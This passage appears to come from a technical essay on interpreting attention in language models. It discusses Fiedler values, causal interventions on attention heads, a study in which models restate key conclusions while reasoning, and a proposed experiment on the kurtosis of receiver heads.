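With opposite value vectors, raising the Fiedler value to 0.60 changes the output, but swapping the first two weights changes it twice as much and leaves the Fiedler value at 0.39. With equal value vectors, neither change affects the output. If researchers raised the Fiedler value and the model began making mistakes, they would still have to show that an equally large change in the output did less damage when the Fiedler value stayed the same. The result could also depend on which pattern they chose, since many patterns have a Fiedler value of 0.60.

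Causal tests can also miss attention that a model normally relies on, because the model may still give the same answer when researchers change that attention. Other heads can take over when one stops working, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. In written reasoning, a later sentence often repeats an earlier result, and the model can correct a mistake. Changing many heads at once would leave fewer ways to compensate, but it would also make the model more likely to end up in an artificial state, as can happen when researchers remove heads.

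Changing the text to influence attention avoids such artificial states but creates a different ambiguity. Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, inserted blank filler between a model's key conclusions and its answer. When the distance grew by 40%, the average pre-softmax attention score for these conclusions fell by 19.2% in one model and 3.3% in another. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding the same number to every score in a row would change the percentages without changing any attention weight.

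Lei and colleagues then had models restate their key conclusions at intervals while reasoning. With three rounds of restatement, accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.65 percentage points. The restated conclusions are closer to the answer and may therefore get more attention. But restating also lets the model correct or clarify what it wrote before, so the gain isn't necessarily due to attention.

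Receiver heads would suit a more direct experiment. Researchers could move a head's attention peaks to other sentences, which leaves its kurtosis the same, or spread its attention evenly, which lowers the kurtosis. If the shape of attention matters regardless of which sentences receive it, spreading the attention should hurt accuracy more than moving the peaks, as long as both change the head's output by the same amount.
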